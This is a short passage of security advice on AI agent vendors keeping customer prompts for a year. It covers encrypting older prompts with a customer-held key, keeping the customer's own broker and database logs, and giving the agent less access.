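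Keeping prompts for a year also gives an intruder at the vendor more account data to steal. The vendor can reduce this risk by encrypting older prompts with a public key whose private half only the customer holds. A small customer may not get all these terms, but it can still keep its own broker and database logs for a year and give the agent less access.
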